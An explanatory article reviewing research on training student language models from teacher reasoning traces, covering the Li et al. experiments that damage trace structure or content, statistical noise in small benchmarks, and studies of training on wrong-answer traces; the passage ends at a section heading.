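# What student models learn from long reasoning traces: structure, content and small curated training sets

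## How reasoning traces are used to train other models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models do better than ordinary language models on problems that take many steps, especially in mathematics and programming. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the attempts that ended in a correct answer more likely. A second model, the student, can then learn to reason in the same way with far less computation, by training on the working that the first model, the teacher, wrote. Researchers call this distillation.

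The written working is a reasoning trace, or "trace" for short. Its length is a count of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes one at a time. A long chain of thought is a trace of thousands of tokens that tries approaches, checks itself and goes back, which makes it very unlike the worked solution at the back of a textbook. Suppose the problem is: how many positive whole numbers below 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5? A short worked solution might run:

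> There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both. The answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46.

A long chain of thought on the same problem, in miniature, might go like this:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 100/5 = 20 multiples of 5, so that's 53. Wait, 15 is on both lists, so I have counted it twice. The shared ones are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, so there are 6. 53 − 6 = 47. Let me try the same method on numbers below 20. There are 6 multiples of 3, 20/5 = 4 multiples of 5, and 1 shared, which makes 9. Listing them by hand gives 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 18, which is only 8. Ah, 20 is not below 20. And 100 is not below 100, so there are 19 multiples of 5. 33 + 19 − 6 = 46.

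Both end at 46, but the second reaches two wrong totals first, and only a check reveals the later error. Real traces are similar. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company's reasoning model of the same name, includes a sample in which the model treats a sum of square roots as a path across a grid, then switches to calculus and gets a neat formula. It writes that this "seems too simplified" and rechecks the derivation before using the formula.

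### From a set of problems to a trained student

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, a study from Berkeley, used a typical method for the field. They first chose hard problems with known answers, since earlier work had hinted that models learn more from hard problems. From NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems, they took past problems from two American school competitions, the AMC and the AIME, leaving out the years they meant to test on. They added programming exercises, along with other mathematics problems that a small language model had rated above a set difficulty.

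Next, a teacher model generated a reasoning trace and a solution for each problem. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an openly available reasoning model, in one version of the dataset and DeepSeek-R1 in another.

The team then compared each final answer with the reference answer, ran the programs to see whether they worked, and discarded the failures. That left 12,000 mathematics traces and 5,000 programming traces from QwQ. When a team generates several traces per problem and keeps only the correct ones, the procedure is called rejection sampling. This kind of filter checks only the final result, so the miniature trace above would pass despite its two wrong totals. A trace that reached 46 through two errors that cancelled out would also pass, but one with forty sound steps and a mistake in the final subtraction would be discarded.

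The last stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training of an existing model to predict the example responses token by token. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as their student, a model with 32 billion parameters that already followed instructions but did not write long chains of thought. For one example, the quantity that training tries to make small (the loss) is

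L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's response, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token after reading the problem and all the teacher's earlier tokens. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's weights slightly so that it gives the teacher's tokens a higher probability. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of leaving the problem's tokens out of the sum, so that the student learns to write responses and not problems.

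This formula has no term for whether a token is true. In the miniature trace, the student lowers its loss by predicting "53" and "47" exactly as it does by predicting "46". The final answer gets no special weight either, and in a trace of 6,000 tokens it accounts for only a handful of terms. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that minimising this loss over long traces compels a model to internalise the causal structure of a problem. That may be true, but the formula has no term for causal structure either, so only experiments can show what a student learns.

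During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but on a test it must continue from its own. An early mistake can then leave it continuing from text unlike anything it was trained on. Yu and colleagues list this problem, called exposure bias, among the known limits of plain SFT. It is one reason to suspect that a student could learn more from a trace that includes a mistake and a recovery than from a solution with no mistakes.

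### DeepSeek-R1 and two disputed claims

Distillation is an old technique, but the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made distillation from reasoning traces common. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning. Partway through, the company sampled several responses per problem from the unfinished model, kept the correct ones, and discarded traces that mixed languages or were otherwise hard to read. It also added material on writing, translation and general questions, bringing the dataset to 804,745 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples, and the 395,285 on mathematics averaged about 6,100 tokens each.

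DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on this data, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, for two or three epochs (full passes through the training set) and with no reinforcement learning afterwards. On the 2024 AIME, the smallest student averaged 28.9%, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which does not write long traces. The 32-billion-parameter student averaged 72.6%. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without the teacher's data, so for models of this size, imitating a strong teacher worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

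Because DeepSeek had published R1 itself, anyone could now generate such traces. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought this was the most surprising part of the release. In a remark that Willison (2025) reposted on his blog that month, Clark pointed out that about 800,000 good samples were enough to turn other models into reasoning models, and that people could now get those samples from R1.

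Within weeks, researchers were asking how much of this data a student model needs and what in the data makes the training effective. This led to two claims, both still disputed.

Li and colleagues argue that the structure of a reasoning trace matters, not its content. Wrong numbers and wrong final answers in the training traces did little harm to their student models, but missing or out-of-order steps made the models perform worse. Yu and colleagues report that several studies found a few hundred well-chosen examples to be enough, including the studies behind LIMO and s1, two small datasets from early 2025.

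A small dataset can be enough to improve a model greatly but not enough to get the most out of it. Li and colleagues trained a student model on 17,000 traces from R1, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 56.7%. DeepSeek reached 72.6% with a closely related starting model and nearly fifty times as much data.

People argue about the two claims because both imply that the student model already had most of the mathematics before training. A few hundred problems can't teach much mathematics, and problems with false arithmetic teach even less, so if a student improves anyway, the traces must have got it to use what it already had. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching a new ability. Yu and colleagues cite work on both sides. Some studies conclude that SFT mainly changes how a model behaves, and others that it expands the set of problems the model can solve.

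### Three meanings of "structure"

Part of the disagreement over the first claim is about a word. Researchers use "structure" for at least three different things.

- It can mean logical order, that is, which step depends on which. In the miniature trace, the trial on numbers below 20 makes sense only after the method it tries out, and the correction makes sense only after the trial has failed.
- It can mean a repertoire of behaviours: the trace contains checking, doubt and backtracking, wherever they fall.
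- It can mean surface format, such as markers around the working, a boxed final answer, or sheer length.

A trace can easily lack one of these and still have the other two. Shuffling the sentences of the miniature trace destroys the order but keeps the behaviours and the format. The short solution, placed between the same markers, has the format and a good order but no backtracking. An experiment that damages one of the three may therefore be weak evidence about the other two.

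Published definitions of structure tend to combine order, behaviour and format. Li and colleagues describe global structure as reflection, self-validation and backtracking across steps that form a logically coherent whole, which covers both order and behaviour, but they count words that signal these behaviours, such as "wait", as content. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that student models need repeated exposure to examples to internalise their "reasoning structure". Part of their evidence is that students trained this way more often finish a trace before running out of space, which is closer to format.

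"Structure" is clearest when it refers only to how the steps of a trace are ordered and depend on one another, including where checks, backtracking and changes of approach occur. "Content" then means the particular numbers, statements and words in the steps, and whether they are right, while "style" means wording and tone. Markers and length are best called "format" rather than "structure", since a student model could copy them without reasoning any better.

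### The tests and their margin of error

Almost all the evidence comes from a few public tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems a year, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely helps. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems that range from easy to fairly hard, and OlympiadBench contains harder, olympiad-level problems. GPQA consists of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry questions written by experts. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Many studies use a subset called GPQA Diamond. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and submitted code is graded by running it. Because these tests are public, their problems may appear in training data. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that their screening could not catch paraphrased test problems,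 which is mainly a concern for tests older than 2024.

Most of these tests are too easy for the best models of late 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard in April 2026 with 98.13%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026), another firm that compares models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September for the same reason. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now also lists MATH-500, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench as legacy evaluations, and does not include OlympiadBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a far harder mathematics benchmark.

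The distillation studies use much smaller open models, for which the old tests are still hard. Kopiczko and colleagues trained student models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model solved five of the 30 AIME problems before training. The scores alone do not show whether results at this scale hold for the largest models.

Small tests also make for noisy scores. Suppose a student has a probability p of solving a problem of a given kind, and the test has n such problems. The standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between the score and p, is

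√( p(1 − p) / n )

On a 30-problem AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a student with a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points, which is nearly three problems. On MATH-500, a student with 88% accuracy has a standard error of only 1.5 points.

Each of the 30 AIME problems counts for 3.3 percentage points in Li and colleagues' scores. The rise from 16.7% to 56.7% means the model solved seventeen problems instead of five, and chance does not explain a gain that large, because the standard error of the difference is about 11 points. They also compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added weights. With 7,000 QwQ traces, LoRA scored 40.0% on AIME and ordinary fine-tuning scored 33.3%, but that is a difference of only two problems, twelve against ten, which is too small to rank the methods.

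Researchers can reduce the noise by letting the model try each problem many times and averaging the results. DeepSeek's team did this with 64 responses per AIME problem. The average over k attempts is avg@k, although DeepSeek's paper calls it pass@1 and Kopiczko and colleagues mostly write Acc@n. A different measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. R1 itself averaged 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, but it solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts.

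Repeated attempts remove only the random variation between attempts at the same problem. Even with 64 attempts per problem, the test still has only 30 problems, and a different 30 might have been easier or harder for the student. When a study compares two students on the same problems, some of that error cancels, so the formula tends to overstate the uncertainty of the difference. However, the formula leaves out random variation from training. Two students fine-tuned from the same model on the same traces in a different order will score slightly differently, and a study that trains one student per dataset cannot distinguish that variation from an effect of the data.

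## Damaging the steps or damaging their order

The claim that structure matters and content does not comes from one set of experiments in February 2025. Li and colleagues damaged a set of good traces in several ways and trained a separate student on each damaged version. If a student scored lower, the damage had either removed something the student needed or taught it a bad habit.

The undamaged set held 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct final answers. Every student started as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and was trained with the same settings. The training was light, with about 48 weight updates per pass through the set at a batch size of 96. The team does not state the number of passes, but *Sky-T1*, its January 2025 post about an earlier model with the same batch size and learning rate, gives three. If these students also had three passes, each had fewer than 150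 updates.

### Six ways to damage a trace

The training responses have two parts. The model works on the problem in a long block of thoughts, then writes up a clean solution. Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are not multiples of 4. An invented response, far shorter than a real one, might run:

> Thoughts
>
> A. The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 20 × 21 / 2 = 210. The multiples of 4 are 4, 8, 12 and 16, which add up to 40. That leaves 210 − 40 = 170.
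>
> B. Wait, 20 is a multiple of 4 as well. So the multiples add up to 60, and 210 − 60 = 150.
>
> C. Let me check the 60 another way. It should be 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 4 × 15 = 60, so 150 is right.
>
> Solution
>
> The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210, and the multiples of 4 among them add up to 60. The answer is 210 − 60 = 150.

Three of the experiments changed what Li and colleagues call content.

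- For the wrong-answer set they edited nothing. They collected about 4,600 traces in which QwQ had gone wrong by itself. Here, QwQ might have stopped after step A and answered 170.
- For the digit sets they replaced 20%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the digits with random ones. At 70%, step A might become: "The numbers from 1 to 70 add up to 28 × 91 / 5 = 294. The multiples of 4 are 9, 8, 37 and 50, which add up to 63. That leaves 817 − 42 = 576."
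- For the keyword sets, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, found the sentences with phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Let me check", and the team removed 20%, 50% or all of them. The miniature would lose the first sentence of B and the first sentence of C. It would still move from 170 to 150 and then confirm the 60.

The other three changed structure. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, split the thoughts into steps at each backtrack, self-check or other break, such as those between A, B and C. The team then damaged 33%, 67% or 100% of the steps.

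- Shuffling might put the steps in the order B, C, A. The thoughts would then open with "Wait, 20 is a multiple of 4 as well" and end at 170.
- Deletion removes steps. At 100% only the solution is left.
- Replacement, which the team calls insertion, swaps steps for steps from other problems' correct traces. Step B might become "Alternatively, let the angle at B be 40 degrees."

The step damage affected only the thoughts, so every one of those examples still ended with QwQ's own correct solution.

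### The scores

The table gives the percentage of problems that each student model solved. AMC 2023 is a set of 40 problems from the competition that comes before the AIME.

| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Undamaged | 89.2 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
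| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All keyword sentences removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced | 77.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues' table lists the starting model's average as 56.7. That must be a slip, because the four scores beside it average 54.2, which the team also uses in a passage on dataset size. The wrong figure makes the student trained on fully shuffled traces seem to have gained nothing, but measured from 54.2 it kept about 2 points of a 12-point gain. By the same measure, the wrong-answer and keyword students kept nearly three quarters of the gain, and the 70% digit student kept about two thirds. The students trained on traces with deleted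 or replaced steps scored below the starting model.

Lighter damage to the steps had much less effect. When the team shuffled, deleted or replaced a third of them, the averages were 62.3, 62.3 and 63.7, no worse than for students trained on traces with damaged content. The two groups' scores separated only when 67% of the steps were damaged, which gave averages of 57.2, 53.5 and 52.0. Making every digit random, a form of content damage, gave by far the worst result. The student could no longer do mathematics at all, which is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the content of individual steps has "minimal impact".

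### How the damaged students write

Li and colleagues also examined the students' test responses. More than 92% of the responses from the student trained on shuffled traces open with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there is nothing yet to reconsider. The student learned this from its training traces, which were divided into steps mostly where the teacher doubts or changes course. Most steps therefore open with such a phrase, and shuffling puts a random step first. The student also refers to calculations and cases that it never introduced.

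This student wrote more than the undamaged one. On AIME problems its responses averaged 18,054 tokens and contained 210 of the keywords, against 13,088 tokens and 143 keywords for the undamaged student. Long answers full of checking phrases were therefore not enough to produce good scores. Similarly, the student trained with 67% deletion averaged 6,798 tokens on AIME, compared with 825 for the starting model, but its average score across the four tests was no better than the starting model's.

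The student trained on traces with replaced steps would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1", or propose a different approach before trying a first one. It also wrote about 5,300 tokens on every test, easy or hard, while the student trained on intact traces went from 3,551 on MATH-500 to 13,088 on AIME. The constant length makes sense if the reasoning the first student was trained on was unrelated to the problems, because it then could not learn that harder problems need more work.

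### How much of the table could be chance

Every AIME score in the table is a whole number of problems out of 30, as it would be if each student had tried each problem once. The undamaged student's 40.0 is twelve problems and the wrong-answer student's 30.0 is nine. The standard error of the difference is

√( 0.4 × 0.6 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30 ) = 0.122

or about 12 points, so a gap of 10 points is no evidence of a real difference. In their introduction, Li and colleagues nevertheless use AIME to contrast the two kinds of damage: randomising half the digits cost 3.3 points, and shuffling 67% of the steps cost 13.3. That is one problem against four.

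The four-test averages are only slightly less noisy, because the 30 AIME problems count as much as the 500 in MATH-500. The standard error of the difference between two students' averages is about 4 points, and nearly all of it comes from AIME and AMC. The keyword results show how far chance can move an average. Removing 20% of the keyword sentences gave 62.3, removing 50% gave 65.9, and removing all of them gave 63.0. There is no obvious reason why removing 20% would do more harm than removing 50%, and most of the 3.6-point gap between them comes from four AMC problems.

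The two large tests, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, are a better guide. OlympiadBench has 675 problems, according to *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025). Shuffling all the steps lowered the score by 7.4 points on MATH-500 (standard error of the difference 2.2) and by 9.4 points on OlympiadBench (standard error 2.7). Both drops exceed three standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be sampling error.

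The structure claim also requires shuffling to do more harm than damage to content. Of the 1,175 problems in MATH-500 and OlympiadBench together, the undamaged student solved about 841, the 70% digit student 798 and the shuffled-trace student 740. The starting model had solved 745, so on these two tests full shuffling wiped out the whole gain. The gap of 58 problems between the digit student and the shuffled-trace student is about two and a half standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a difference. The digit student's loss of 43 problems relative to the undamaged student is nearly two standard errors, so damaged digits probably did some harm too.

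These results don't account for variation between training runs. The team reports that they trained only once, in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) that accompanied a later version of the study, so the size of that variation is unknown.

Evaluation settings can also cause large errors. The untrained Qwen model scores 84.8 on MATH-500 in the table, 81.4 in NovaSky's *SkyThought* (2025), the same team's code repository, and 76.2 in *Sky-T1*. QwQ scores 33.3 on the 2024 AIME in the February study and 50.0 in the repository. If the team tested all the damaged students in the same way, as it presumably did, comparisons within the table still hold. But repeated runs of one model can differ widely even with fixed settings. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters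 twenty times each, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on AIME and AMC, and recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests.

### Disorder, falsehood and dose

Shuffling the steps did real harm, probably more than randomising 70% of the digits. Whether this makes structure more important than content depends on whether shuffling damages only structure and randomising digits damages only content.

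In the shuffled miniature, step B comes first. Its arithmetic is still correct, but "as well" now refers to nothing, and no earlier step produces the 210. When step A comes last, it gives 170 as the result, but the solution then gives 150. Shuffling leaves every sentence intact but makes many of them false or unsupported in their new positions. It also trains the student to write down results before working them out, which is harmful when the model has to produce its own numbers on a test. This could hurt the student's performance even if the order of the steps had no value of its own.

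Randomising the digits damages structure as well as content. Step C checks the 60 in step B, so that number links the two steps. Random digits break the link, leaving only the words to show that one step checks another. Students that tolerate 70% random digits are therefore also tolerating some structural damage.

The training loss explains the collapse at 100%. Suppose the correct digit at some position is 6. In the 70% set, a 6 still appears there in 37% of cases, because the team left 30% of the digits alone and a tenth of the random replacements happen to be 6. Each of the other nine digits appears in 7% of cases. A student that fitted these frequencies perfectly would still favour the 6 by about five to one. At 100%, all ten digits appear equally often, so a student that fits the data writes digits at random.

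This assumes that the random digits were uniform and that the student can work out the right digit from the problem and the surrounding words. If so, the good scores with 70% of digits randomised show that a student can average out random errors, not that it can do without correct numbers. A set with 90% of its digits randomised would be a useful test, because the right digit would still be the most common, appearing 19% of the time against 9% for each wrong digit. Consistent errors, such as a multiplication rule that is always wrong, would not average out, and the digit experiment did not test them.

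The amounts of damage are also hard to compare because they have no common unit. Randomising 70% of the digits leaves every word, every operator and the order of the steps in place, while replacing 67% of the steps removes two thirds of the thoughts. The result of the comparison also depends on the amounts chosen. A student scores 63.7 with a third of the steps replaced and 62.0 with 70% of the digits randomised, a gap well within the noise. With all of the steps replaced it scores 44.5, compared with 2.7 when all of the digits are randomised.

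That last comparison may also be unfair because the students with damaged steps still saw a correct solution at the end of every example and could fall back on writing one. Li and colleagues do not say whether they changed digits only in the thoughts or in the solutions too. If they changed the solutions, the student also trained on random final answers, and a score near zero would be no surprise. If they changed only the thoughts, the student scored near zero despite training on 4,618 correct solutions.

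Deleting steps also shortens the traces, a confound the team acknowledges. They introduced replacement to keep the length roughly constant, but it removes the content specific to the problem along with the order. Shuffling is the cleanest of the three because it keeps all the steps and changes only their order, but it still makes steps false in their context. Results are mixed on synthetic tasks, where a program can check each step. Heavy shuffling and swapping were clearly harmful in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), while students in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) learned as well or better from traces that belonged to other problems.

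The wrong-answer result has held up better. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) also finds that student models from several families keep most of the gain when trained on traces with wrong answers.

### Short solutions, LoRA and other students

Li and colleagues also trained a student on ordinary short solutions from NuminaMath instead of long traces. It scored 70.4 on MATH-500, 13.3 on AIME, 55.0 on AMC and 36.4 on OlympiadBench. Its average of 43.8 is about 10 points below the starting model's and slightly below that of the student trained on traces in which every step came from another problem. Well-ordered steps evidently do not help much when there are so few of them. The training also shortened the model's answers on every test, to averages of between 515 and 948 tokens.

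The team prints a short and a long response to a problem that asks how many whole numbers n make a certain square root real. In the short response, the model derives that n must be both above 1,000 and at most 100, notes the contradiction, drops one of the conditions and answers 100. In the long response, the model tests a number from each interval, twice questions whether it has counted n = 100 correctly, and reaches the correct answer, 901.

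Earlier studies had found that LoRA, which trains only a few added weights, was much weaker than ordinary fine-tuning for teaching knowledge. If long reasoning depended mainly on new knowledge, a LoRA student should therefore fall behind. With 7,000 QwQ traces, the LoRA student was within 1.2 points of the ordinary student on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench, and with 17,000 traces it was within 2 points. On AMC with 17,000 traces, LoRA scored 90.0 and ordinary fine-tuning 70.0, a lead of eight problems for LoRA. The team concludes that the students learned patterns of reasoning rather than deep knowledge. The scores fit that conclusion but are only indirect evidence for it, since they show only that a small change to the weights was enough.

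In a separate series with 4,000 to 64,000 traces from R1, the student's average rose from 54.2 to 69.4 by 16,000 traces, and the student kept improving with more data. On other tests, ordinary fine-tuning on 17,000 QwQ traces lowered the score on grade-school mathematics in several languages from 42.3 to 33.0, but raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 74.1 to 78.4.

All the damage experiments used one student model, and other models learn from undamaged traces to very different degrees. Training on 17,000 traces from R1 raised the average score of Qwen2.5-14B from 34.1 to 63.1, but the instruction-tuned version went only from 52.5 to 57.0. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.3 to 12.3. A student that gains so little from undamaged traces might well respond differently to damaged ones.

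### The published version and later tests

In November 2025 the team published a revised version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), in the proceedings of a language-processing conference. The new title drops the February version's ending, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" A chart that stops at 70% damage replaces the table of damaged sets, and the text no longer mentions the collapse with all digits random. Instead of "minimal impact", the team now writes that training on incorrect content still leads to significant gains, a claim their scores support much better. In a new limitations section, they add that most of their conclusions come from small datasets and may not apply to distillation on DeepSeek's scale.

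The list of student models also changed. In February the team named eight and reported that seven had improved noticeably. In November they left out Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reported that the seven models they named improved noticeably.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the whole experiment with several training runs per dataset. The closest later test is in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), in which Ding, Cui and colleagues looked for a way for companies to show users a model's reasoning without letting rivals train on it. They moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning behind it, as a textbook states a theorem before the proof, and removed talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Rewritten this way, Step C of the miniature would start with "150 is right" and then give the multiplication.

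A 32-billion-parameter student averaged 54.17% on the 2024 AIME after training on the original traces and 46.88% after training on the rewritten ones. Students of other sizes lost accuracy too. The rewriting avoids the main objection to shuffling, because a conclusion that comes before its reasons is still true and still belongs to the problem. Ding and colleagues attribute the loss to the limited computation a model can do for each token, which often prevents it from reaching a correct conclusion without first writing out the steps. On this account, the important part of the structure is that results come after the work that produces them. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of order. The 32B figures also reflect the removal of self-talk, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model that did the rewriting may have introduced errors.

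Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, found the opposite pattern in an experiment with no training. They gave three large reasoning models their own finished traces and made them answer at once. On traces for the 2025 AIME, shuffling the lines changed accuracy by no more than one point, but masking the digits reduced it to 0%. A finished trace usually contains the answer, so the model only has to find it, which it can still do when the lines are shuffled but not when the digits are masked. A student model taking a test, however, has no finished trace to search and has to produce each intermediate result before it can use it.

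## Training on traces that reach wrong answers

Editing a trace can easily break more than the experimenter intended, so another way to test whether content matters is to leave the traces unedited and sort them by final answer. One student is then trained on the correct traces and another on the wrong ones. Li and colleagues did this with a single student model, which kept nearly three quarters of the gain when trained on wrong-answer traces. Later studies used more student models and mostly found even less harm.

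### Two piles from the same problems

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* used 3,000 problems from a public mathematics collection. A small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted each problem 16 times, and a program checked its final answers against the reference answers, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. The researchers trained four student models on each group of traces, with three passes through the data, and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems with 16 attempts per problem. The table gives each student's average score in percent.

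| Student | Before training | After correct traces | After wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

The Qwen3-4B student did slightly better with wrong traces, while the Llama student kept only 79% of the gain it made with correct ones. The team also trained every student with a loss that sums −p instead of −log p, and the Llama student then kept 95%. Overall, the team reports that wrong traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the gain that correct traces gave. The gain is the fairer measure, because accuracy includes what a student could already do. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, training on wrong traces and training on correct ones differed by about a point on average.

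The set of wrong-answer traces had a small advantage in size, with 16% more traces, so students trained on it for the same number of passes also received 16% more weight updates.

These traces are also short, averaging 1,337 tokens, because the teacher worked with its long "thinking" mode off. Most are closer to careful worked solutions than to long chains of thought. The team repeated the comparison with thinking mode on, which raised the same teacher's average to about 9,000 tokens. The Qwen3-4B student then scored 46.5% after correct traces and 44.4% after wrong ones, so the wrong traces produced 92% of the gain that correct ones did. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 20.9% and 20.4%, less than it had with the short traces. Correct and wrong traces also gave similar results when Google's Gemma 3 was the teacher, and when the training questions were about science instead of mathematics.

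The team then tested students on the problems they had trained on. A student that memorised the answers in its wrong traces should do worse on those problems than before training. Instead, the Qwen3-4B student's score rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, almost as high as the 36.4% it reached after training on correct traces. This is good evidence that the student did not simply store the answers, but it had little opportunity to do so. Each problem contributed between eight and nine wrong traces on average, and if these ended in different numbers, there was no single wrong answer to memorise.

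### Adding wrong traces to a few correct ones

The same team also asked whether wrong traces help when correct ones are scarce. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student on 512 correct traces for 15 passes, and it averaged 20.4% on the five mathematics tests. When they added 2,560 wrong traces to the same 512, the average rose to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew towards 5,120.

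Some of that gain may come from longer training. At the team's usual batch size of 128, fifteen passes through the 512 correct traces take about 60 weight updates, while fifteen passes through the mixed set take about 360. A student trained for 360 updates on the correct traces alone might also have improved, since Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset can help a lot. The experiment still shows that adding the wrong traces was better than discarding them and training for only about 60 updates.

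### Wrong answers come from harder problems

Sorting traces by whether their answers are correct also sorts them by difficulty. If a teacher attempts each problem 16 times, a problem it solves 15 times adds one trace to the wrong-answer set, while a problem it solves once adds 15. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* draws its correct and wrong-answer sets from the same 3,000 problems, but hard problems make up a larger share of the wrong-answer set. If students learn more from hard problems, that benefit could hide some of the harm from the errors.

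Kopiczko and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results. They used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Olmo3-7B as the student, and every training run made 6,400 weight updates. After 16 passes through 400 traces, the student trained on traces with wrong answers averaged 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 37.3% for the one trained on traces with correct answers. On the 2025 AIME, the student trained on correct answers scored higher, with 34.2% compared with 33.3%. Both gaps are smaller than one problem out of 30.

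The difference on GPQA was larger, 29.3% against 23.4%, but it may have little to do with skill at science. After a single pass through 6,400 traces, the two students scored 4.5% and 3.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they usually gave no usable answer. An answer that runs out of space counts as wrong, so the later gap could partly reflect how often each student finished. These results are good evidence that training on wrong traces does no serious harm, though they only weakly support the claim that it works better than training on correct ones.

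*OpenCodeReasoning* (2025), a study of programming traces, provides more direct evidence about difficulty. The researchers ran the teacher's programs against tests and made two training sets of 151,251 solutions each, one of programs that passed and one of programs that failed. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.3% on LiveCodeBench after training on the failures and 47.0% after training on the successes. On CodeContests, another programming test, the scores were almost equal, at 15.5% and 15.3%. The researchers found that the failed programs came from harder problems.

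A fairer comparison would use only problems that have both correct and wrong traces, and take equal numbers of each from every problem. The 16 attempts per problem in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* would make this possible. If models trained on the wrong traces still did as well as those trained on the correct ones, problem difficulty could not be the reason.

### How much of a wrong trace is wrong

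A final answer is a crude measure of what comes before it. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* includes two attempts at the product

8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004

Each fraction has the form (n + 1)/n, so nearly everything cancels in the product. In the correct trace, n runs from 1 to 501, which gives 502. The wrong trace uses the same method correctly except that n runs from 2 to 502, which gives 503/2.

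The team acknowledges that many of its wrong traces are "near-correct" in this way, because a competent teacher wrote them, and limits its conclusion mainly to small, local errors. The experiment therefore tests whether a student can learn from mostly good traces that contain a bad step, but not whether it can learn from traces in which most of the mathematics is false.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a more serious error. A graph shows how far Sam has driven between 6 a.m. and 11 a.m., with labels of 0, 40, 80, 120 and 160 miles on every second grid line. The trace gives the labels' positions correctly but then counts 40 miles for each line instead of 20. It arrives at 320 miles and 64 miles per hour, when the right figures are 160 and 32. It then checks the 320 miles against the graph, and again by adding up the hourly distances. Both checks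 repeat the misreading and confirm the wrong figure, so a student trained on this trace gets repeated examples of checking that fails to catch the mistake.

### The case that wrong traces generalise better

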